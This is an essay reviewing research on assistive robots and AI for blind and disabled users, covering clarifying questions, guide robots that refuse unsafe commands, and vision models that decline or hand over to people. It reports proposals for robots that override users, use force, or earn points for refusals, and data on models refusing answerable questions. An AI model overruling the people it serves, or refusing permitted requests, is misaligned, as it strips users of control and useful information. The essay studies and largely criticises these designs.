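People often point at a bowl instead of describing it. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes a robot that tries to work out what "that" means from several cues and asks only if it fails. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) goes further by calculating whether a question is worth asking.

The robot estimates how well each object fits the direction of the finger. Separately, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores how well each object fits the words. The robot multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. In 100 real scenes, it found the correct target 83% of the time, compared with 51% from pointing alone and 46% from words alone.

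In one test with several bottles, the two most likely candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot ignores very unlikely objects, so the likelier bottle's probability becomes 0.54 / 0.95, or about 0.57. If fetching the right bottle earns a reward of 1 and asking a question subtracts c, then fetching the likelier bottle without asking has an expected reward of about 0.57. Asking a yes-or-no question that separates the two bottles raises this to 1 − c if c is below 0.43, so the robot should ask in that case. The robot asks about a feature that distinguishes the candidates, such as colour or position, and that the user has not already mentioned.

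Asking questions raised the share of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%. That is promising but weak evidence, because it is an increase from 20 successes to 22 in 24 trials (eight tasks, each repeated three times). Lu and colleagues decided against calibrating the model's scores because that would take a huge dataset. Their robot handles gestures, which KnowNo doesn't, but without calibration it has no guarantee of success. Its calculation counts a wrong object as zero, so fetching the wrong medicine scores no worse than fetching nothing.

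The pointing model may also work poorly for blind users. It assumes people aim by lining up their fingertip with the target by eye, and its margin of error comes partly from studies of how accurately people locate things by sight. The software accepts a gesture only when the finger is fairly straight and slow-moving for three observations in a row, which could exclude someone with a tremor.

### Voice control for a wheelchair-mounted arm

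People who use wheelchair-mounted arms usually steer them with a joystick, one direction at a time. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) presents a cheaper arm that takes spoken orders. A language model turns each order into a form with fields for the object and the destination, and a separate program checks the form before the arm moves. If the user says "Bring that", the object is missing, so the system asks her to name it. If she is talking to her carer, the arm should do nothing.

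In this design, an empty field is enough to trigger a question, so the model doesn't have to report that it is unsure. But if the model fills in the wrong object, the form looks complete, and the check may miss the error.

The system handled 55 of 60 spoken phrases correctly and delivered the object in 16 of 20 attempts. When someone said "stop", the arm stopped all 20 times, typically 0.21 seconds after the end of the word. An arm moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel about 4 centimetres in that time. The stop command works without the language model or an internet connection, which matters for an arm that brings a cup to someone's mouth.

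The first author spoke all 60 phrases, and the researchers haven't yet tested the arm with wheelchair users. A person with slurred speech might have trouble naming an object when prompted or saying "stop", so the arm should also have a button or switch within her reach.

### What users said about being asked

Feeding robots provide better evidence about disabled users. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that has six ways to pick up a piece of food with a fork and can ask the user which one to use. It asks only if the possible gain from the answer outweighs the predicted burden on the user.

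To predict that burden, the researchers had people answer a robot's questions online, often while doing another task. The participants were 14 people with limited mobility, 3 occupational therapists who simulated limited mobility, and 89 people without limited mobility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average burden was 0.40 for the people with limited mobility and the therapists combined, and 0.36 for the other participants. The model also accounts for recent questions.

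In a test with real food, 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried three versions of the robot: one that never asked, one that always asked, and one that asked selectively. The selective version asked mostly about banana, which is soft and hard to pick up. This version succeeded 26% more than the one that never asked and increased users' workload 47% less than the one that always asked.

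The participant with multiple sclerosis rated all three versions as low effort. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this was because the replies were easy and the participant was used to asking for help every day. The participant also said that wearing sensors to measure workload would itself be stressful. One person can't speak for all disabled users, but this case is a reason not to assume that they find every question a burden.

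The simulation shows how that assumption could backfire. A robot that tries to spare disabled people effort could end up feeding them less reliably. With burden estimates from people without mobility limits, the robot asked about 87% of the food items and scored 0.67 for success. With estimates from people with limited mobility and the therapists, it asked about only 33% and scored 0.34, barely above the 0.29 for never asking. A robot that always asked scored 0.73 and did about as well as the selective robot on a combined measure of success and burden. The simulation tested only banana and carrot, so the exact figures don't mean much.

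*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) shows the same pattern in an example where a robot has to diagnose why it failed at a task. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 82%. That threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. If a user replies slowly, making it easier to reply would usually be better than letting the robot guess more often.

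Long series of questions are clearly tiring. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave, for example how fast it should move and how close it should come. They watched videos of the robot and gave their views in three ways:

- A questionnaire took about four minutes.
- Free comments, spoken or typed, took about six minutes.
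- Choosing between pairs of options would have taken 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

The comparisons were by far the most demanding. One participant was so tired after them that the next method also felt hard. Free comments took longer than the questionnaire but felt less mentally and physically demanding. The questions were about general preferences, so a robot can ask them once, before it starts work. It has to ask questions such as "Which bowl?" during the task, but it would need fewer of them if it already had the user's preferences.

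### Ways to reply without clear speech or steady hands

The form of a question determines who can answer it. A yes-or-no question like MIGU's needs only two signals, so nodding or pressing a switch would be enough. KnowNo's short list of options could also work with a switch if the robot reads them out one at a time. The wheelchair arm's request to name the object is the hardest to answer, especially for someone who speaks with difficulty.

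There are several other ways to control a robot arm, and most could carry a reply as well:

- **Eyes:** *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) describes an arm for people who can't rely on speech or their limbs. The user looks at a small pictogram attached to an object to select it, then chooses a task by gaze. The small pictograms reduce accidental choices.
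- **Joystick:** In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), the user steers the gripper towards an object and the robot offers to finish the job. If it doesn't offer, the user can ask why. Only the experimenters have tried this.
- **Tongue, muscles or brain:** *A Quantitative Analysis of Activities of Daily Living* (2021) lists a wireless device in the mouth that lets people with paralysed limbs control an arm with the tongue, as well as systems that read muscle or brain signals.

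Gaze won't work for most blind users. For someone who is blind and has limited speech and movement, spoken yes-or-no questions answered with a switch would probably work best. The robot should repeat the choice before it moves, because a user can press the switch by mistake as easily as a robot can mishear a word.

It also matters whom the robot asks. A participant in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), a study with disabled people about eating in company, wanted a confused robot to say "please explain" or "I don't understand", and to deal only with the person using it, not with anyone else at the table. The choice of food belongs to the person eating it, even if a carer might answer faster.

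A robot that remembers earlier answers can ask fewer questions. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model fills in a user's preferences from past conversations. If the robot remembered which bowl the woman with the tablets likes for her soup, she would have one less question to answer every day. Relying on memory to choose her tablets would be less safe, because the tablet she usually takes is the one she has already taken.

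## Guide dogs and guide robots that refuse an unsafe command

Derner tested a household robot's refusals only on written orders, whereas guide dogs refuse spoken orders in real traffic. If a blind handler says "forward" at the kerb while a car is turning towards them, a well-trained guide dog stays where it is. Guide-dog schools call this intelligent disobedience, which means ignoring a command that would endanger the handler.

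Some researchers want guide robots to refuse unsafe commands, as guide dogs do. The case is strong when the robot only has to stand still in front of a car or a drop, and it gets weaker the more the robot has to guess what the person wants. There is little evidence either way, because none of the studies reviewed here tested a refusal with blind users.

"Forward" is an underspecified command. It leaves out "unless a car is coming", and the dog's training supplies that exception.

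### How schools teach a dog to refuse

Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robotic Companions*, interviewed 23 guide-dog handlers and five trainers about how handler and dog share the work. The handler keeps track of where they are and chooses the route, while the dog keeps them both from colliding with anything or falling along the way. At a crossing, according to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens until the traffic is moving parallel to her path and then says "forward", while the dog watches for cars that are turning or running the light. According to Israel Guide Dog Center's *How does a dog know when to cross the street*, dogs can't read traffic lights, so the handler decides when to cross.

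A guide dog catches only some of its handler's mistakes. One trainer told Hwang and colleagues that a dog will stop for a car that is very close but may misjudge one that is fast or far away. The guide-dog school Pilot Dogs said in its 2023 lecture on traffic that "a correct response can never be guaranteed".

The Seeing Eye's booklet *Stage 3* (2024) describes four months of training with an instructor, during which dogs learn to refuse to cross against traffic or to step off a subway platform when there is no train. Halfway through, and again at the start of the fourth month, the instructor wears a blindfold while walking with the dog to avoid giving it unintentional hints. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) also describes a dog that stops at a wide gap between the kerb and a bus, and one that takes a detour around building work.

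Handlers have to keep practicing the skill afterwards. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) recommends a drill on most walks. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side, and says "forward" just before it passes in front of her. She gives no hand signal, because a driver who saw it might stop to let her cross. If the dog stays put, she praises it. If it starts to move, she pulls back on the handle and says, "No, watch!"

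So the handler rewards the dog for disobeying her. She can also ruin the training by habitually stepping into the road as she says "forward", which teaches the dog that she wants instant obedience. A dog can instead become so wary of traffic that it "sticks" at kerbs, in which case Pilot Dogs advises stopping the drill for a few days.

A dog also can't explain why it refuses. "They can't communicate why, but they just stop," one handler told Hwang and colleagues. Handlers feel around with a foot or a hand, and if they find nothing they may go ahead anyway. The interviews include accounts of people who tripped off a kerb or fell into a pool after doing so. A trainer also described a former client who died in a subway station. She had heard a train, was sure it was hers, and told her dog to board when there was no train in front of them. These accounts are recollections of incidents with dogs,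 not accident records or evidence about machines, but they show that a warning can fail if the person doesn't know what it is about.

### Five steps from a command to a refusal

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that matches or surpasses a guide dog, including its ability to disobey. Suppose the woman with the tablets is walking to the pharmacy with such a robot. It stops at a kerb, and she says "hop up", the usual command for urging on a dog that has stalled. In their proposal, the robot works through five steps:

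1. It has standing aims, above all to keep her safe.
2. It works out what she wants at the moment, which is to reach the pharmacy.
3. It infers how she plans to get there. If there are two crossings nearby, it has to work out which one she means to use.
4. It checks whether her command conflicts with its aims. A car is coming, so it does.
5. It decides what to do about the conflict. It can wait, lead her to the other crossing, or ignore the command altogether.

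If there is time, the robot should first try to resolve a conflict by asking the user about it or explaining the problem. Mirsky and Stone would include the number of conflicts resolved this way in the robot's score. They don't consider a wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't need to know where its user is going.

In the later *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) imagines a case where the robot has to look further ahead. A handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing she can't safely use, so the robot should suggest another route before they get there. Mirsky also ranks disobedience on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3 because it briefly takes control.

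### How a robot can detect the conflict

The fourth step is the easiest to build, at least for solid objects. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, use a method called action shielding. For each step the robot could take, the software predicts where both the robot and the person will be next, draws an outline around their present and future positions, and uses a laser sensor to check for anything inside it. If it finds something, it rules out that step or makes it less likely, and the robot chooses another.

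In simulated buildings with perfect sensors, the best shielded version completed 96% of its walks without a collision, compared with 32% for a version without a shield. With noisy sensors, the figures were 84% and 52%. The shield protects the person as well as the robot, which matters because the two may need a wider gap together than either does alone.

The robot also has to allow for badly timed commands. If the user says "left" too early in a corridor, it should take the next available left turn, or stop if there isn't one. *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) describes a different approach, in which the user's direction only influences the robot's choice among 40 possible paths, and the robot takes the one that scores best overall. A blindfolded handler could therefore give a direction without timing it precisely.

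This is convenient, but it makes obeying and refusing harder to tell apart. If an obstacle outweighs the user's "left" command, the robot could go straight on, and if she is keeping track of her own route, she might believe she has turned. A shield has a similar weakness, because it can rule out a step without telling her. The robot needs a separate way to announce that it isn't doing what she asked.

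### A robot that is rewarded for refusing

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, describe refusal mathematically. A handler proposes a move, and a robot either obeys, which takes them both to the next position, or refuses, which leaves them where they are. The handler knows whether a move leads straight to her goal but can't tell a harmful move from any other. The robot can. It collects points as follows:

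| | Command is harmful | Command is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Robot obeys | −1 | 0 |
| Robot refuses | +1 | −1 |

The robot does best by refusing every harmful command and obeying all the others. If a safe route exists, the handler and robot reach the goal when both play optimally. The robot gets no points for arriving, so it doesn't need to know where the handler is going. Even if a machine couldn't manage the second and third of Mirsky and Stone's steps, it could still block a dangerous move.

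The result assumes a robot that always recognises harm, and real ones don't. If q is the chance that a command is harmful, the average points for a single decision are:

refuse: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

obey: q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 0 = −q

Refusing is better when 2q − 1 > −q, or when q is above one third. A robot trained on these points could walk a person into the road with a 30% chance of being hit. The points suit the game, where the robot faces no uncertainty, but a developer would have to change them for a street. If refusing earns no bonus and a collision counts as 1,000 times worse than a needless refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, as it did for asking about the medicine boxes. A robot this cautious would stop constantly unless its sensors were excellent.

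Hornig and Mirsky also identify "safety traps", groups of positions from which no harmless move leads to the goal or out of the group. For example, the woman might be on a traffic island between two roads that are never safe to cross. Each time she says "forward", the robot refuses and earns another point, so its score rises while she remains unharmed but stranded. Removing the bonus and deducting points for lost time would at least stop rewarding this. The game also assumes that the surroundings never change, whereas a gap in real traffic may open if she waits.

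### Guide robots that blind people have tried

Research with human participants has mostly focused on how a guide robot should feel and sound. In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 18 blind or low-vision people, including three guide-dog users, walked with a four-legged robot that an operator controlled. In one task they went to a restroom and back, once with spoken explanations and once without. Fourteen of them rated the robot against their usual cane or dog on a scale from −2 to +2. The average rating was +0.67 when the robot was silent and +1.48 when it spoke.

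Every participant in the study gave the top rating to announcements about obstacles and wet floors, while a couple found constant directions redundant or tiresome. This suggests that users would welcome an explanation when a robot stops, though the robot in the study kept following the command while it gave its warnings.

The handle also affects signalling. Sixteen of the 18 people preferred a rigid handle to a leash. With a leash, they sometimes mistook a sidestep for a turn. A stop should also be easier to feel through a rigid handle. The physical link also lets the person object. Most people who had a view on how firmly the robot should hold its course wanted it firm, because that felt reliable, but three liked a looser gait that let them stop the robot or pull it back.

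Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, built a robot that holds a conversation. If the user says "I'm thirsty", it names places that might help and gives the travel time and number of doors on the way to each. It also describes the surroundings during the walk. The researchers recruited seven legally blind people but excluded one from the analysis for not meeting the vision requirement. Participants asked for a conference room and walked there three times, with different amounts of speech. A hidden operator again moved the robot, for safety. Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

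| | Speech only before the walk | Surroundings described | Surroundings and route described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to it is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| It helps more than other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| It can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| Communication is easy | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| I would prefer a guide dog | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

With six people, the dip in the safety score is equivalent to one person giving one point less, so it means very little. Hayamizu and colleagues count the last row as a success for their full system, but as they worded the statement, a higher score means a stronger preference for the dog.

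In a separate simulation, GPT-4 played the user and made 77 vague requests that did not name a destination. The system chose a suitable place 94.8% of the time, and this rate fell by only about five percentage points when the researchers garbled the user's words.

Hayamizu and colleagues expressly leave out cases where the robot disobeys a command. Their system does decline to go to a place it doesn't know, and tells the user so, but it does this because it lacks knowledge, not because of danger. The participants probably didn't encounter this refusal, since they all asked for a room the robot knew.

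An earlier project, *See Spot Guide* (2024), compared Boston Dynamics' robot Spot with a guide dog, with the help of a handler. Its table lists intelligent disobedience as a skill the dog has, but as only "possible" for the robot. So no one has yet measured how blind people react when a robot won't move, whether they understand why, or how often they go ahead anyway.

### Stopping for no reason

A needless refusal at a kerb usually delays the user by a few seconds, but such refusals could easily outnumber the useful ones. Suppose a woman says "forward" 1,000 times at crossings, and 20 of those commands are unsafe. Her robot blocks 90% of the unsafe commands and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones. The robot then makes 18 useful refusals and 49 needless ones, so nearly three out of four are mistakes. These figures are illustrative, and they assume better performance than models achieved when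 finding vehicles in street photographs.

The user would soon learn to distrust the robot's stops, and if she overrode them all, she would lose the benefit of the 18 useful ones. A guide dog handler has the same problem with a dog that refuses to move on from kerbs, but she can retrain the dog. A robot's faults may come from software its user can't change.

Part of the remedy is to let users decide what counts as a reason to stop. One handler in the study by Hwang and colleagues taught her dog to ignore anything less than two inches high, while another wanted his to stop at every crack and tree root. A robot with a single factory setting would either stop too often for the first handler or risk letting the second trip.

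A guide dog may stop or step back in the middle of a crossing when a car cuts across its path. Pilot Dogs tells the handler to stay aligned and encourage the dog onwards once the car has gone. A robot that stops in the road, even needlessly, has to start again promptly, still facing the far kerb.

### Protecting the wrong goal

A robot may also refuse because it has misunderstood what the person is trying to do. Two handlers told Hwang and colleagues that their dogs had made a similar mistake, taking them to a familiar grocery shop when they were on their way somewhere else, and that they had to correct the dog with a firm "No". Several participants in the study by Kim and colleagues worried that a robot might make this kind of mistake too, for example by taking them to the wrong Starbucks.

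The robot in Mirsky's route example could make the same mistake. It predicts that the next turn will lead the handler to a dangerous crossing, but she may be planning to stop before the crossing or to meet a friend there who will walk her across. If the robot guesses wrong but only suggests another route, she can correct it in a sentence, whereas if it refuses to turn, she can't make the trip.

It seems reasonable to let a robot refuse outright only when it can tell that a command is unsafe without knowing its user's goal. A car about to hit her is bad for her wherever she is going. When the robot's objection depends on a guess about her plans, it should give its opinion and then do as she says.

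A guide dog that walks around building work changes the route slightly without asking, and its handler can feel the change through the harness. A guide robot that chooses a longer route should tell its user before taking it, because the user has to know where they are.

### Who gets the last word

The most serious objection is that a machine that overrules a disabled adult for her own good is paternalistic. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that a care system should support its user's autonomy and that disobedience may conflict with this. But they also want the robot to be able to make the final decision in dangerous situations and to use reasonable force to stop its handler.

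Mirsky adds that people should keep ultimate control over what such systems do, but gives that control to the designers, not the users. In one of the paper's examples, a grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. Few writers would tolerate that, and there is no reason to expect blind people to be more tolerant of a device that overrides them.

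Handlers accept refusals from dogs. Popular Science's *Robots can't replace guide dogs* describes a Finnish study of 13 assistance dogs and their owners, in which one person recalled having to "relinquish control and trust the dog". But that trust develops over time, after the handler has chosen to have a dog, spent weeks training with it, and learned roughly what it can and can't do. Hwang and colleagues interviewed a handler who had worked with guide dogs for 34 years but, after nine days with a new one, didn't yet trust it with her life. Handlers also tend to take responsibility for accidents, which they might be less willing to do if a robot had overruled them.

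Another handler, who grew up in New York, urges her dog along narrow stretches of subway platform that it regards as unsafe. Guide-dog schools teach people not to do this, but sometimes there is no other way through, and she knows the station better than the dog does. The woman who died in the subway was confident too, and a rule that the handler can always overrule the guide would not have protected her. But if the guide always had the final say, the handler from New York would have been stuck.

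The New Yorker knew about the platform edge, but the other woman wrongly believed there was a train. If a robot had told her, "There's no train here," it would have corrected the belief behind her command, and whatever she did next would have been her own choice. This is the best argument for having a robot explain its refusals, which a dog can't do.

The robot has to stop first and then give a short reason, such as "Car from the left," with more detail if the user asks. Mirsky cites research in which explanations on request improved operators' trust and performance more than fixed ones did. The reason can be wrong, because a model that falsely detects a car will report one. The user can listen for the car, but silence doesn't rule one out, since an electric car may be too quiet to hear. If the robot stopped because its camera is blocked, it should say so rather than report a hazard it hasn't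 detected.

Stopping is also a much milder way for a robot to overrule its user than holding her back. If the robot stands still and she disagrees, she can let go of the handle and use her cane. A robot that pulls against her takes away that choice and could knock her over. Force might be justified in the last second before a collision, but the robot would need far better evidence of danger than it needs to stop, because a false alarm would cause a fall instead of a delay.

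Whether the handler can override a refusal could depend on what the robot has detected. One word from her should be enough if the robot has stopped for a crack, a narrow platform or a route it rates poorly, because she may know more about these than it does. If it detects a moving car, the robot could refuse to lead her however often she says "hop up", keep checking, and tell her when the car has passed. She would still be free to walk without it.

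Users could practise refusals and agree to them in advance, which would make a refusal much less like being overruled. A new user might practise in a car park, with a colleague rolling a soft dummy car across her path, until she knew how a refusal felt and how to override one. She could set the thresholds for refusal herself and change them later. Guide-dog handlers already practise in much the same way at quiet side roads.

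## Declining to answer and handing over to a person

A guide robot can refuse by standing still. An assistant that only talks can decline by saying that it can't identify something, for example when the woman's thumb covers the name on her box of tablets. She still has a headache and doesn't know what is in the box, so declining only helps if it leads to another way of finding out, such as a clearer photograph or a person who can look.

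Most models rarely decline to answer unless instructed to, and some then decline far too often. Human helpers can answer many of these questions, but the best-known volunteer service tells people not to use it for street crossings or anything critical to their health.

### Questions the picture can't answer

In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people and used the replies to design five tests. The tests covered cultural details in images, questions in several languages, braille, assistive devices and short videos. They then gave the tests to twelve openly available models.

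The models correctly handled only 7.7% to 17.7% of the questions that asked for information the video didn't contain. Telling them they could reply "Not enough information" either helped little or made them refuse questions they could have answered.

*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) introduces the study with a scene much like the one in the woman's kitchen. A person holding two nearly identical medicine boxes picks the one the AI indicates and later finds out it was the wrong one. The article gives no name, date or place, so the scene is probably an illustration and shouldn't count as a reported near miss.

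The twelve models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used 300 questions about ordinary, unedited photographs. Half were unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail was too small or hidden. The best of three commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, declined 22.5% of the unanswerable questions. It did better on questions about text or symbols, but still answered about half of the unanswerable ones.

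Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, wrote 1,721 questions about short videos of household activities and daily tasks, half of them filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the questions that could not be answered from the video, and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 39.4%. In a smaller test that replaced the video with a blank one, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of the questions and Gemini declined 43%. A user whose hat has slipped over the camera could therefore still hear a description of something the camera can't see.

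### Telling a model to decline

He and Chen also asked the models directly whether a viewer could reliably answer each question from the image, yes or no, and this made a large difference.

| | Unanswerable: declined by default | Unanswerable: spotted when asked | Answerable: wrongly rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
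| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

Suppose a user photographs 1,000 labels, 200 of them unreadable, and the models do as well as they did in this test. By default, GPT-5.4 mini would decline 24 of the unreadable labels and make up an answer for the other 176. If it checked each picture first, it would fail to flag only 21 unreadable labels, but it would also reject 79 readable ones. With the same check, Claude Haiku 4.5 would fail to flag about 3 and reject 493 readable ones. That many needless rejections might be bearable for medicine, where taking a second photograph is a small inconvenience, but not for reading the post.

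Small models in the same study seemed to detect missing evidence but usually answer anyway. He and Chen trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-3B as it prepared to answer. The classifier could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones about 91% of the time, but the model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable ones. The researchers suspect that training mostly rewards giving an answer. Jian and colleagues suspected the same cause when models failed to ask clarifying questions. He and Chen's remedy requires the model to choose "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it writes anything else, which raised the share of correct decisions from 59.3% to 88.7% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

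A second AI can also check each answer, but it may reject correct answers too. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on university-level science questions, some of which they had made unanswerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable questions on its own and 82.9% with a checker, but its score on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

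The newest models seem to decline unanswerable questions without refusing as many answerable ones. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-6.1 Terra that it could answer, guess or decline, it declined 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and only 0.3% of the answerable ones. It did worst when the object was in view but too small or blurred, like the name on a bucket label, declining only 65.3% of those questions. This is a problem for anyone photographing medicine boxes.

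### The case for a guess with a caveat

These scores don't fully reflect what users lose when an assistant declines to answer. If only half a label is visible and the assistant replies "I can't determine that," a blind person misses information that a sighted person would get from the visible half.

Zhang and colleagues are unusual in measuring this. They separated questions with no relevant evidence from those where a visible clue narrows the answer, and counted a guess worded with a term such as "probably" as the right response to the second kind. By default, GPT-6.1 Terra gave a suitable guess to only 3.3% of the questions with a clue. It usually reached the answer the clue supported, but stated it as fact. Given the choice of answering, guessing or declining, it guessed suitably 49.8% of the time and declined 19.6% of the time.

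Developers can make this worse by training a model to refuse. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B to decline whenever the answer wasn't visible. It then refused 91.6% of the questions with a clue, and its refusals of fully answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. They trained another copy on the same questions, but for the 147 with a clue, the training answers were guesses in the form "Probably X, because C". That copy guessed suitably 40.4% of the time and refused 2.1% of the answerable questions.

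The device's reason for its guess is particularly useful to a blind person if she can check it. If she hears "Probably the shampoo, because the bottle has a pump", she can feel for the pump. "Probably the painkiller, because the box is blue and white" would be useless to the woman with two boxes in the same colours, and dangerous if she heard only the first half.

A device may also refuse when it has enough evidence to answer. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, Lachi, a legally blind recording artist, describes testing Ray-Ban Meta glasses for Consumer Reports. The glasses would describe people's clothes, hair and even shoe brands, but not their gender or race. They also wouldn't read a licence plate, although they could read a street sign at the same distance. Lachi accepted privacy and bias as reasonable concerns but missed the information, which would help in finding a friend in a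 crowd.

Refusal rates can also differ between models and between groups of people. In *VISTA* (2026), a comparison of six older models, Phi-3.5-Vision refused to describe 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL also refused often, usually with a remark about not judging by appearance. The other four refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so the high rates were not inherent to the technology.

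The people in a picture also have an interest in this. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) require anyone who deliberately submits a picture of other people to Be My AI to have those people's permission for the app to process their faces. A blind person can hardly get permission from everyone at a party before asking who is there, though a sighted person can look round the room without it.

A VisionPal user asked for a best guess with a caveat. That suits a question about eye colour better than one about a blurred dose. But refusing to discuss medicines at all would also be a mistake. If the assistant can clearly read the name of the blood-pressure tablets, it should tell the person asking that the box doesn't contain the painkiller, and decline only the question about the dose.

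### How to decline usefully

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) gives an example of declining badly. ChatGPT told a blind participant to check a sign or ask someone nearby, and the participant wondered whether that might make a blind person feel dismissed. Another participant, who was looking for an umbrella in an unfamiliar room, wanted the assistant to "tell me what to do to help it help me".

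The assistant should name the problem and give an instruction the user can follow: "Your thumb is over the name. Hold the box by its ends." If a second picture fails too, it can offer to call someone. Zandi and colleagues recommend this kind of handover whenever a task exceeds what the model can do reliably. But a model that doesn't detect the gap in its evidence won't make the offer. For medicines, it would be safer for the developer to include the offer every time.

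A person can often succeed where the model fails. Sighted people could recognise the products in all the flawed photographs that Garg and colleagues used, including the many that the best model got wrong.

### Volunteers and trained interpreters

Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The caller's phone sends one-way video to the volunteer, and the two can talk. According to Be My Eyes, the service is free and available around the clock, with volunteers who speak 185 languages. Lachi notes that Ray-Ban Meta glasses also work with the app and have a "Call a Volunteer" option in their settings.

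Aira is a paid alternative whose professional interpreters work from home. Aira (2024) requires them to pass a background check, sign a non-disclosure agreement and train in orientation and mobility, the skills blind people use to get around. They receive the caller's GPS position at the start of a call, so they can use a map as well as the camera.

The word "this" can still be unclear with either service. The helper sees only the camera's view, so if both boxes are on the table, a volunteer has to work out which one the woman means, just as a model does. But people did far better than models in the pointing tests, and a helper on a live call can also ask. According to AIDB, an institute for deaf and blind people in Alabama, an Aira agent may ask the caller to move the camera for a better view. The woman could also pick up one box and hold it closer, so that both of them know which one she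 means.

Aira has a more formal rule for requests like "over there". Its newest interpreters can do everything except navigation until they finish their training, and Aira publishes examples of what counts as navigation. Shopping for groceries and finding a toilet in a large, unfamiliar airport count, but checking whether an item is on the shelf in front of you and walking from room to room at home do not. If a call turns into navigation, an interpreter who hasn't finished training can transfer it. If the caller prefers to stay with that interpreter, the interpreter explains that they can describe the surroundings but can't give directions or help with obstacles.

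An AI assistant could do the same. A model that reads signs well but judges distances badly could tell the user that the exit sign is ahead, say that it can't guide her there, and offer to call someone who can.

### Their rules on roads and medicines

Be My Eyes tells users not to use the service to cross the street. According to its terms, crossing involves too many variables for volunteers or AI, and neither replaces a cane, a guide dog or a human guide. Video also reaches the volunteer with a delay, so a car may be closer than it looks.

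Before a caller decides to cross a road, an Aira interpreter can say how many lanes there are, whether the crossing runs at an angle, and whether anything is in the way at the near or far kerb. But Aira warns that interpreters can't predict when it is safe to go. Once the caller steps into the road, the interpreter stays silent unless the caller has asked beforehand for basic information about veering, obstacles and the distance to the far kerb.

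That is very close to what the delay calculations suggested for machines, which was to ask questions at the kerb and give only short corrections on the road. It also means that a handover doesn't fully answer "Can I go now?", because the person on the line will describe the junction but leave the decision to the caller.

Be My Eyes has confusing rules about medicines. Its terms say users must not rely on Be My AI to read a prescription dosage or to check food for something they are allergic to. If they do, the company strongly urges them to have a person review the result before they act, and elsewhere in the terms it mentions volunteers as a way to get such a review. But the same terms forbid using the service, including its volunteers, for "any critical purpose that could affect your health or safety".

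Read strictly, the terms don't allow the woman to use the app for her tablets at all. Her pharmacist can tell her whether a second dose is safe, but can't see the box over an ordinary phone call. Unless she has a braille or talking label, she may need one person to read the label and another to advise her about the dose.

### What a handover costs

Handing over to a person is fairly easy in a kitchen but nearly impossible halfway across a road, because a call takes longer than a photograph. The user has to wait for someone to answer, explain what she wants and aim the camera while she talks. She also needs a connection and enough battery. Syracuse University advises Aira users to bring a portable charger to longer events.

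The quality of human help also varies. A low-vision user who writes for Perkins School for the Blind looked for the guidance Be My Eyes gives volunteers on how to help and found there was none. Aira trains its interpreters but bills employers based on how long and when their staff use the service. Some places, including more than 60 airports, pay for visitors to use it, so a traveller may have a professional helper at the gate but not at home.

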